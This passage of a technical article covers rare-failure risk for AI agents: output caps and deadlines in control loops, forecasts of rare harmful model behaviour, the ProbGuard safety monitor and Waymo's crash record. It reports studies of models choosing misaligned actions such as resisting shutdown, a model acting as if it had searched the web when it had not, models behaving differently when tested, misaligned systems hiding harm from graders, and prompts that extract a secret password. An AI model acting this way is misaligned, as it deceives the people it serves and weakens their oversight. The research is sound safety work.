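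The bound is only as accurate as the times used to calculate it. Software enforces the cap exactly, but the times per token that Feng and colleagues measured are fitted averages, and a worst case has to allow for other work on the same hardware.

A timer can also stop the loop from waiting past its deadline, even if token speeds are unknown. But it does not show that the model can answer in time. Unless the software also cancels the request, the server may keep generating the abandoned answer and delay the next one.

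### When the cap cuts off the answer

A token cap replaces a late answer with an incomplete one or with none. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) therefore treats "unfinished" as a third outcome alongside correct and incorrect. It gives three responses by the same model to one problem, finding the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. One reached the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another gave 353, which is wrong, after 3,032. The third was still testing 43 when it reached the cap of 4,096 tokens, so it contained no answer.

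For a given cap, the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct within the cap) = P(finished within the cap) × P(correct, given finished).

A test that counts only finished answers leaves out those cut off by the cap on output length, so it can make a model with a tight cap look much more reliable than it is.

A reasoning model may reach the cap before it writes any of its answer, because its reasoning tokens count towards the cap. The cap can also cut off an agent's tool call midway. Anthropic's Claude documentation, *Stop reasons and fallback*, advises developers to retry the request with a higher cap when this happens. In a control loop, the retry would have to fit within the same deadline, so the formula needs a separate term for it.

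A cut-off command may look complete. If the model is about to set a flow to 150 litres per minute and the cap falls after "15", the truncated text is still a valid number. Software should therefore check why the model stopped, which Anthropic's interface reports with each answer, and discard every answer that hit the cap. The loop then needs a defined response to a missing answer, such as keeping the previous setting or handing control to a fallback controller.

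Chen calculated that tightening the cap to 32,768 tokens would have lost almost no correct answers from any of the models. At 8,192 tokens, the loss would have been 4.6 percent for Nemotron Nano and 7.3 percent for Nemotron Super, but only 0.01 percent for Llama. Wrong answers tend to be much longer than correct ones. For Nemotron Nano, the median length was 9,924 tokens for wrong answers and 1,833 for correct ones. A moderate cap therefore removes mostly wrong answers, but the caps in the five-second example are far below 8,192 tokens.

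Engineers can prevent cut-off answers by restricting the model to a grammar in which every permitted output is shorter than the cap, but the model then has no room to reason before it chooses an action.

### Deadlines and a busy server

In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) measured what happens to answers when a deadline is strict and the server is busy. In their simulated laboratory, a model decides whether to accept or reject a sample, and the system rejects the sample if the answer is late. The correct decision can be calculated exactly, so the researchers could score every answer. They do not suggest using a language model where such a calculation exists.

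In one experiment, researchers ran Qwen3-8B on a single GPU and sent it bursts of 8 or 56 simultaneous requests, with a 45-second deadline. At each load, they scored 72 answers in which the model reasoned before deciding.

| | 8 requests | 56 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to first token, from the start of the burst | 2.1 s | 10.0 s |
| Speed of each answer | 35.8 tokens/s | 17.4 tokens/s |
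| Mean arrival time | 39.4 s | 87.4 s |
| Total server output | 140 tokens/s | 438 tokens/s |
| Valid answers on time | 79.2% | 1.4% |

At the higher load the server produced three times as many tokens per second, but only one of the 72 answers met the deadline. Most of the extra delay arose during generation, because each answer progressed at half the speed. An answer of n tokens arrives on time only if, roughly,

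n ≤ r·(s − t₀),

where r is its speed, s the deadline and t₀ the time of the first token. This limit fell from about 1,500 tokens to 600, while the median answer at the higher load had about 1,260. Even this estimate was optimistic. It uses average timings, and it predicts that 11 percent of the answers would arrive on time. When the model answered directly, it needed only seven tokens, and every answer met the deadline at both loads.

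The worst time per token depends on how many requests the server accepts at once. A bound derived from tests on an idle server no longer holds when other agents share the server.

A second experiment shows that the deadline can remove the most useful answers. Claude Haiku 5.5 made 1,200 decisions with the option to reason first, and the researchers then applied a 2.1-second deadline to the recorded answers. They scored each answer by how much better it was than rejecting the sample, on a scale where accepting a good sample scores about 1. The 45 percent of answers that met the deadline scored 0.051 on average, while the late ones scored 0.251. Almost all the answers that met the deadline involved no reasoning, perhaps because the model reasons mainly about harder cases.

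If quality and punctuality are measured separately, the expected gain per decision is the average gain of all answers, 0.16, multiplied by the on-time rate, which gives 0.073. The system actually gained 0.023. Comparing only similar decisions lowers the expected gain to 0.047, still twice the actual one. Answering directly gained about 0.048. In a repeat with 300 new decisions, late answers were again worth more than on-time ones, but direct answers no longer gained more than the system did.

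The results were much worse when timed from the moment the laboratory reading became available. Preparing and spacing out the requests took a median of 4.6 seconds, and this delay alone made at least 96.5 percent of the answers miss the 2.1-second deadline. The reading is the relevant starting point for a control loop because the physical process continues while the software prepares its request.

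Barazandeh and colleagues also tried requesting a direct answer and a reasoned one at the same time. The system used the reasoned answer if it arrived in time, used the direct answer if only that one did, and rejected the sample if neither did. On recorded answers, this slightly outperformed the better single mode at each deadline, at 1.78 times the cost of reasoning alone. A live trial with 600 new decisions was inconclusive.

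## Forecasting rare behaviour of language models from small samples

An output cap limits how long a language model can run, but its answer may still be harmful. The closest counterpart of a pWCET for harmful answers is a forecasting method from Anthropic. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested models on 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast the worst case among as many as 90,000 queries.

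### Elicitation probability

A model may comply with a harmful request only once in 10,000 answers, so a test that samples one answer per request would almost certainly record a refusal. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much such tests miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The model produced a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it always chose the most probable token, but to 74 percent at least once when they randomly sampled 10,000 answers per request.

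Jones and colleagues therefore assign each query an elicitation probability p, the probability that an answer to it shows a given behaviour. They define three measures of risk for a deployment of n queries:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ.
- The aggregate risk is the probability that at least one answer shows the behaviour if the model answers each query once, or 1 − Πᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

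Suppose 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁵. The worst-query risk is 10⁻⁵, and the behaviour frequency is zero for any threshold above that. But the aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)^100,000, or about 63 percent.

### A line through the ten highest scores

To forecast the three measures, engineers need to know how high the elicitation probabilities of the rarest queries are. Jones and colleagues first convert each probability into a score,

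ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. If the maximum score of a large sample follows a Gumbel distribution, as extreme value theory allows, S falls exponentially at high scores. Its logarithm is then a straight line:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

With m evaluation queries, the i-th highest score receives the estimate S = i/(m + 1). An ordinary least-squares fit to the ten highest scores gives a and b. Setting S = 1/n then gives the score that one query in n exceeds, and the corresponding probability:

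ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

Suppose engineers test 999 queries and the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line. The tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁸ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. These two points give a = −3.32 and b = −14.28, so for 100,000 queries

ψ = −(11.51 − 14.28)/(−3.32) = −0.83

p = exp(−exp(0.83)) ≈ 0.1.

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries halves the exponent of p:

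| One query in | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻² | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹ | Forecast |

None of the tested queries would elicit the behaviour more than once in 10,000 answers, but the forecast for 100,000 queries includes one that elicits it once in ten answers. The same line gives a behaviour frequency of one in 5.4 million for a threshold of 0.5.

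The result depends heavily on a few scores. A line from 10⁻⁸ through 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴ would give 0.01 for 100,000 queries, and a line through 10⁻³ would give 0.38. Using ten points reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it remains.

Wartel and colleagues also chose the Gumbel distribution for execution times, with the shape ξ fixed at zero. Jones and colleagues justify it by analogy. A language model's error falls roughly as a power of the effort spent on training, and trying more queries resembles putting more effort into a search. This analogy makes the straight line plausible, but only a comparison with real data can show whether it holds.

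### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, the behaviour was giving harmful information on one of 19 topics. Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries per topic, then split them into small evaluation sets and large deployment sets. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and the base versions of both. To save computation, they usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model.

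A second experiment used multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown. Its 100,000 "queries" were system prompts, the standing instructions that give a model its role.

The log-normal method, used for comparison, fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the highest ones. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude.

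| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful information, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful information, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Harmful information, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices, behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk for harmful information had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. They were within one order of magnitude 72 percent of the time, so the other 28 percent must have missed by more than three orders on average.

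The Gumbel-tail method's advantage over the log-normal method depended on the size of the evaluation set. With 100 evaluation queries and 10,000 deployment queries, it was no better. With 1,000 evaluation queries and 90,000 deployment queries, its average error was 1.2, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal method.

For safety, underestimating risk is worse than overestimating it. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk for harmful information 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal method.

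The small errors for misaligned choices make the forecasts look more accurate than they are. On questions where no evaluation prompt had made the misaligned option more likely than not, the errors were 0.19 and 0.28. Developers need a forecast in these cases because testing did not reveal the risk.

A smaller experiment sampled repeatedly from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any answer that contained a key term, instead of using the specific sentence. When the worst-query risk rose above 0.5 only in deployment, the method predicted this 75 percent of the time.

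Estimating a small p by repeated sampling takes many samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations so that it produces harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the original model gives a certain answer with probability 10⁻⁶ and the altered model with probability 0.01, each occurrence counts as 10⁻⁴. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than when sampling from the original model, though the method requires access to the model's weights. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes direct estimates of this kind as complementary to forecasting, since they can supply the elicitation probabilities that a forecast starts from.

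### The counterpart of each part of a pWCET

| Timing estimate | Behaviour forecast |
|---|---|
| One run of the program | One query |
| Execution time | Elicitation score |
| Time budget | Threshold τ |
| Exceedance probability | Behaviour frequency |
| Inputs and hardware states in service | Queries in deployment |
| Independence between runs | Independence between queries |
| Representative tests | Evaluation queries from the same distribution as deployment queries |
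| Clock | Target sentence or grader |

Jones and colleagues had better evidence for their extrapolation than Wartel and colleagues. They could check each forecast against the deployment set, whereas nobody knew the true tail of the Airbus programs' execution times. They also extrapolated less far, by at most three orders of magnitude, while Wartel and colleagues extrapolated from a few hundred runs to a probability of 10⁻¹⁶.

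But a pWCET is meant to be an upper bound, while p(n) is only a typical value for the worst query. Even if engineers knew p(n) exactly, the worst of n independent queries would exceed it with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 63 percent. To reduce this to 1 percent, they would have to use the value for 100 times as many queries. In the example with 100,000 queries, that raises the forecast from 0.1 to 0.56 and requires extending the line by another two orders of magnitude.

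### A kind of query that the sample lacks

Newer tests of the method have been less favourable. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured how likely each model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they selected for its large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for a deployment set only eight times as large.

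They trace the errors to three causes. Chance variation in the highest scores usually makes the forecast too high, because the standard estimate i/(m + 1) tends to make the fitted line too steep. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. Curvature in the tail can make the forecast too high or too low. Finally, deployment may contain a rare kind of query that the evaluation set lacks, which makes the forecast too low.

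Schwarzer and Niekum built two tests around this last cause. In the first, a model has to keep a password secret, and 0.32 percent of the prompts are especially effective attacks. An evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contains none of them, while a deployment set of 891 usually contains at least one. In the second, an agent crosses a grid, and about 0.15 percent of the layouts are full of traps. Scores on ordinary layouts may give no information about how the agent behaves among traps, and in that case better curve fitting cannot help.

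To fix this, they fine-tune the model to minimise the forecast's error, using many random splits of the training data into small evaluation sets and large deployment sets. This reduced the squared error on new tasks by a factor of about 60 in the password game and 14 on the grid, and also lowered the worst-case risk. But the training data contained the rare attacks and the trap layouts, so the result does not extend to dangers that nobody thought to include.

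### The tail belongs to the prompts as well as the model

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. Instead of extrapolating, they approached the rare event in stages. For Qwen3-14B, they started with 1,000 random prompts and kept the tenth with the longest answers, which had at least 440 tokens. They generated variations of these prompts that also passed 440 tokens, kept the top tenth again, which now had at least 645, and repeated the process. In the last group, 33.1 percent of the answers reached 20,000 tokens. The probability for the original prompts is therefore

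0.1 × 0.1 × 0.331 ≈ 0.0033.

This took 2,800 answers. The method needs no access to the model's internals, and Eshra and colleagues also used it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. At the highest reasoning settings tested, the estimated probability of reaching 20,000 tokens was 1.3 percent for GPT-5.4 and 0.03 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The prompts are artificial strings generated with the help of a second model's vocabulary. Changing the second model changes the distribution of prompts, which shifted some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For Nemotron Nano 9B v2, the probability of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens was 54.5 percent with one set of prompts and 0.93 percent with another. In Chen's experiment with maths problems, the same model's 99th-percentile answer length was 18,096 tokens. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against treating their estimates as rates in actual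 use.

Even rewording a single request can change the estimated probability of a harmful response by orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had a model paraphrase harmful requests in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated elicitation probability was 5 × 10⁻¹² in the original wording and 1.5 × 10⁻³ in the most effective paraphrase. They also used a random 30 percent of the paraphrases to predict the worst case among the rest. The predictions were good, but the test was easy because both groups contained versions of the same requests.

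### Forecasts for real deployments

Developers can make the evaluation set more representative by drawing it from actual use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI. They took conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in these replies as their forecast for the new model.

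Forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 were fixed before the rates after release were examined. Across three releases, forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for cases where the model used the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, but they were closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

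Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, not from changes in what users asked. This is encouraging for chatbots, but an agent in a plant depends much more on its environment. For OpenAI's own coding agents, a second model simulated the results of tool calls. When it had access to the original records and code, another model could not reliably tell the simulation from real use. A physical process would need a simulator of comparable quality.

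The method is also likely to miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

A language model might behave differently when it is being tested. Realistic conversations address this problem, which does not arise in timing analysis because a processor runs the same way whether or not someone is testing it. When Williams and colleagues had a model classify records of conversations and tasks, it labelled as tests 98.9 to 100 percent of the records from conventional tests and 5.4 percent of those from real use.

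### Adversaries and new operating conditions

Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, though they acknowledge that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model and that people may put it to new uses. Schwarzer and Niekum tested one such shift in the password game by evaluating the model only on the mildest kind of attack and deploying it against the others. The squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also proved that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount far enough out in the tail. Engineers therefore cannot rule out a dangerous shift by checking that typical queries look the same.

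Jones and colleagues reply that developers should keep measuring after release. Developers can calculate elicitation probabilities for live queries, refit the line as data arrive, and forecast how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. This should work for gradual changes but offers little protection against sudden ones. If a sensor fails for the first time today, last week's data don't show how the model behaves with a failed sensor. An adversary who finds a query that elicits the behaviour can also send it repeatedly, so its rarity in past traffic no longer limits the risk.

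### Recognising the behaviour

Forecasting a behaviour requires a way to recognise it. Jones and colleagues scored specific sentences, which takes little compute but misses every other wording of the same information. In the password game, the score covers only the first token of the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from one untrained model and found the password in 388, but in 170 of these it appeared only after the first token.

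A language model can grade whole answers, but this adds a new source of error. Angell and colleagues note that such graders make mistakes, and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could hide harmful behaviour from them. Williams and colleagues' graders rely partly on the written reasoning of the model being graded, which may not always reveal its intentions. For an agent in a control loop, the grader would also need information about the state of the plant.

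### Errors that follow one another

In a control loop, the agent's actions help determine its next inputs, so the inputs are not independent. An agent that fills a tank too much must make its next decision with the tank nearly full, a state that may have been rare in the tests.

Suppose an agent gives an unsafe command once in a million decisions, and the plant can tolerate two in a row but not three. If errors were independent, the probability of three in a row from a given decision would be (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. But suppose each unsafe command leaves the plant in an unfamiliar state, where the next command is unsafe with probability 0.1. The probability is then

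10⁻⁶ × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁸,

which is ten billion times higher, although the rate in ordinary states is the same.

Errors can also cluster because the input stays the same. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated large numbers of simple maths problems from templates. In three examples, a single value of one quantity accounted for 81 to 86 percent of a model's errors. The open model gpt-oss-20b, for instance, often failed when the problem contained the fraction 2/7. A majority vote over several answers removed random errors but not these. If an agent had a similar weakness with a certain sensor reading, it might fail in every cycle until the reading changed.

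### ProbGuard

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, present a monitor that models how one situation leads to the next. Engineers choose a few yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. From recorded runs, ProbGuard counts how often each state follows another and builds a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The probability of staying safe from state s is

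P(s) = Σ P(s → s′) · P(s′), summed over the next states s′,

with P = 0 for unsafe states. ProbGuard intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold θ.

Suppose the robot has left the kitchen with the stove on. At each step, it returns and finishes safely with probability 0.30, stays away with probability 0.65, and exceeds the permitted time with probability 0.05. The probability P that it eventually finishes safely satisfies P = 0.30 + 0.65P, so P = 0.30/0.35 ≈ 0.86. This is below the monitor's threshold of 0.9, so the monitor would warn the agent before it has broken any rule.

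Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024:

| Response to a warning, θ = 0.9 | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Tell the agent about the risk and let it choose again | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop the agent | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Stopping the agent prevented most unsafe runs but also most of the useful work. It is an option only where stopping is safe, as it is for most kitchen tasks but not for an aircraft in flight.

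ProbGuard was also tested on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with handwritten rules and contains no language model. The monitor warned before the violation in all seven scenarios. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and the average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across scenarios. At θ = 0.7, the longest average rose to 38.66 seconds, but the false-alarm rate was 100 percent. A warning time of 0.01 seconds is too short for any response, since the monitor's own calculation takes about 0.1 seconds.

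Wang, Poskitt and colleagues built each Markov chain from only 30 recorded runs. For driving, they would need 185 to 1,016 runs to be 95 percent confident that the calculated probability is within 0.1 of the true one. For the household tasks, a stronger guarantee that covers more properties would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs. An error of 0.1 may be acceptable for a warning but is far too large for estimating rare failures.

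Even with enough runs, the guarantee assumes that the chosen conditions capture everything relevant about the past. A language-model agent bases each decision on the text accumulated during the task. Two runs can therefore be in the same state, with the stove on and the robot outside the kitchen, but have different texts. If one text contains an earlier false statement that the stove is off, ProbGuard would still assign both runs the same probability of staying safe.

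## What Waymo's driving record can show about rare failures

Engineers can put a system into service and count its failures instead of extrapolating from a small sample. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has the largest record of this kind for a learned driving system. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, mostly in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area.

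### An 82 percent reduction in injury crashes

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas. The human figures come from police crash records and traffic counts for passenger vehicles on similar roads, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upward, because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. It counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault.

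| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

These rates imply about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the numbers are 3 and 58.

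Waymo calculates 95 percent confidence intervals for its crash rates by assuming that crashes follow a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events with a constant average rate. For 183 crashes, this method gives a range of 157 to 212, or a reduction of 79 to 85 percent from the human rate if that rate is exactly right. For 3 crashes, the range is 0.6 to 8.8, or a reduction of 85 to 99 percent.

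The intervals cover only chance variation, not errors in the human benchmark. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities and that it cannot adjust for the time of day. But the benchmark would have to be badly wrong to explain the whole difference, since even with no correction for under-reporting, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent.

The comparison could also favour Waymo because many people drive old cars. A study led by the insurer Swiss Re therefore compared Waymo with recent models over 25 million miles, and found 90 percent fewer claims for bodily injury. The result has also been stable over time. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Kusano and colleagues had already found an 80 percent reduction in injury crashes after 7.1 million miles.

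The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own assessment in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its researchers judged for themselves which crashes were serious enough to report to the police, and counted 64 in about 50 million driverless miles. That was 68 percent below the human rate, but Waymo's rate was higher than the human one in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84 percent fewer injury crashes, though they include later driving and measure a different outcome.

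According to Quartz (2026), analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and that catastrophic crashes are too rare to judge. Waymo agrees that deaths are too rare to judge, and does not report them separately.

### The rule of three

A clean record does not prove that a failure is impossible. If a failure has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest p that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 percent confidence:

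(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

p ≈ 3/n,

since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a single failure the 3 becomes 4.7.

Waymo recorded no crashes with serious injuries in Los Angeles or Atlanta, so its table shows a 100 percent reduction for both. In Los Angeles, 67.1 million miles give an upper bound of 3/67.1, or 0.045 crashes per million miles. The human rate there is 0.15, so Waymo's is at least 70 percent lower. In Atlanta, 8.6 million miles give a bound of 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22, so the record there is too short to show any improvement.

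For comparison with the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the miles have to become hours. At an assumed average of 25 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles take about 10.9 million hours. For a type of failure that has never occurred, the bound is

3 / 10,900,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour,

which is almost 300 times the aviation limit. Reaching 10⁻⁹ would take 3 billion hours, or 75 billion miles, without that failure. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by December 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so it added about 100 million in the next six months. At that pace, 75 billion miles would take more than 370 years.

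### Why testing falls short of 10⁻⁹

Two papers from 1993 explain why engineers cannot easily get around this arithmetic. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a probability of 10⁻⁹ of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so engineers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for a single failure.

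They also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the improvement after each bug fix. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The last would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. Running several independently written programs and letting them vote does not solve the problem either, because the programs may fail on the same inputs, and ruling this out at such low failure rates would require equally long tests.

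Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief and updates it with evidence. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, the chance of a further t hours without failure after t₀ clean hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for some time without a failure thus has an even chance of running for as long again without one. If Waymo has not seen a particular failure in 10.9 million hours, the chance of another billion hours without it would be only about 1 percent.

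An observer with good reason to trust the system before the test can be more confident, but most of that confidence has to come from other sources. A developer's earlier successes provide some of it. If a development method has produced n adequate systems in n attempts, the same kind of reasoning gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next will be adequate. After ten successes, that probability is about 92 percent, which is far too low for flight software.

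Littlewood and Strigini do not consider the 10⁻⁹ requirement excessive either. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

### Comparison with human drivers

Roads have a much less demanding benchmark, the human driver. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how many miles it would take to compare a driverless car with the average American driver, at 95 percent confidence:

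| What the test should establish | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The rate to within 20 percent, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is below the human rate, if it is truly 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

For the second row, estimating a rate to within 20 percent requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 events. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles. The third row allows a 20 percent chance that the test misses a real improvement.

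Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove self-driving cars safe by test driving alone before releasing them. The blog post *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* objected to how others had used this result. It also said that a car ten times better than people would need far fewer miles, but that the first cars were unlikely to be that good. Waymo's cars have been more than five times better than people on injuries, which is why their injury record is already conclusive.

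Waymo's driving record is too short to support a conclusion about deaths. It is almost as long as the 275 million miles in the first row, but that figure applies only if nobody has died, and it is based on a national average that includes freeways and rural roads. An operator who wanted to compare an AI agent with the staff of a chemical plant would also need a reliable record of how often the staff make dangerous errors.

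### Other evidence, and its limits

A less demanding target is also possible if the rest of the system can prevent accidents, a question Bishop takes up in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* If only one software failure in 1,000 leads to an accident, the software's failure rate can be 1,000 times the accident limit. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that set 10⁻⁴ per demand as the lowest failure probability that can be assumed for safety-critical software, so plants also need separate protection.

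Simulation can supply far more hours than a fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. They add that the remaining doubt then concerns the test itself, including whether the software that judges each result is correct. Suppose a simulator shows no failures in many billions of hours, but there is one chance in 1,000 that it leaves out a situation that makes the car fail once in 100,000 hours. The expected failure rate is then at least

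10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁸ per hour,

ten times the aviation limit, and more simulated hours cannot reduce it. Strigini has reason to take such doubts seriously. In Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, he starts from the observation that expensive analyses claiming very low accident rates are often wrong.

Engineers can also estimate the number of serious accidents by counting precursors, which are less serious events that happen more often, and multiplying by the share that lead to serious accidents. But that share may differ between humans and machines. Serious crashes make up about 5.7 percent of injury crashes in Waymo's human benchmark. That share predicts about ten serious crashes among Waymo's 183 injury crashes, but there were only three. The estimate was too high here, but it could just as well be too low for a machine with different weaknesses.

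### Cars in closed freeway lanes

In May 2026, Waymo stopped driving on freeways after several cars entered sections closed for construction. It had resumed by the end of July, as Holt reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). The problem then recurred, and on 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Cars had repeatedly driven into active work zones. One had also tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic, as Campbell reported in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

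Waymo paused all freeway rides, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It continued city driving and freeway tests with trained specialists on board (EconoTimes, 2026, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*). The California DMV's restriction applies until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

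The freeway incidents are consistent with the 82 percent figure because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where the company says it has driven too few miles for a comparison. The figure also counts only crashes, and a car can drive past a row of cones many times before anyone is hurt. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted from the freeway incidents, Fortune reported in November.

Even if the comparison had included freeways and the incidents had caused crashes, the average could have hidden the problem. Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes a closure, and that the cars' injury rate on those miles is 100 times their average. In 271.3 million miles, this would amount to about

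27,130 × 67 / 1,000,000 ≈ 1.8 crashes,

which would be lost in a total with a confidence interval of 157 to 212. The miles on ordinary roads provide no evidence about closures. For the rule of three, the relevant number of trials is the number of closures the cars have met. If they had passed 300 without entering one, the bound on the probability of entering the next would be 1 percent.

The trials may not be independent either. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation, so a single weakness can put many of them into closed lanes. Human drivers' errors vary more from person to person.

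### Evidence after a software update

The rule of three assumes the system stays the same throughout the trials, but Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many software versions. Waymo defends this as common practice in vehicle safety research, and notes that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for a statistical comparison. It approves each new version through a separate process, which includes simulation and a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

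Pooling is reasonable for measuring the effect of the whole programme so far, but it gives much weaker support to claims about rare failures of the latest version. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the system. They see no way to become confident in a fix except to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

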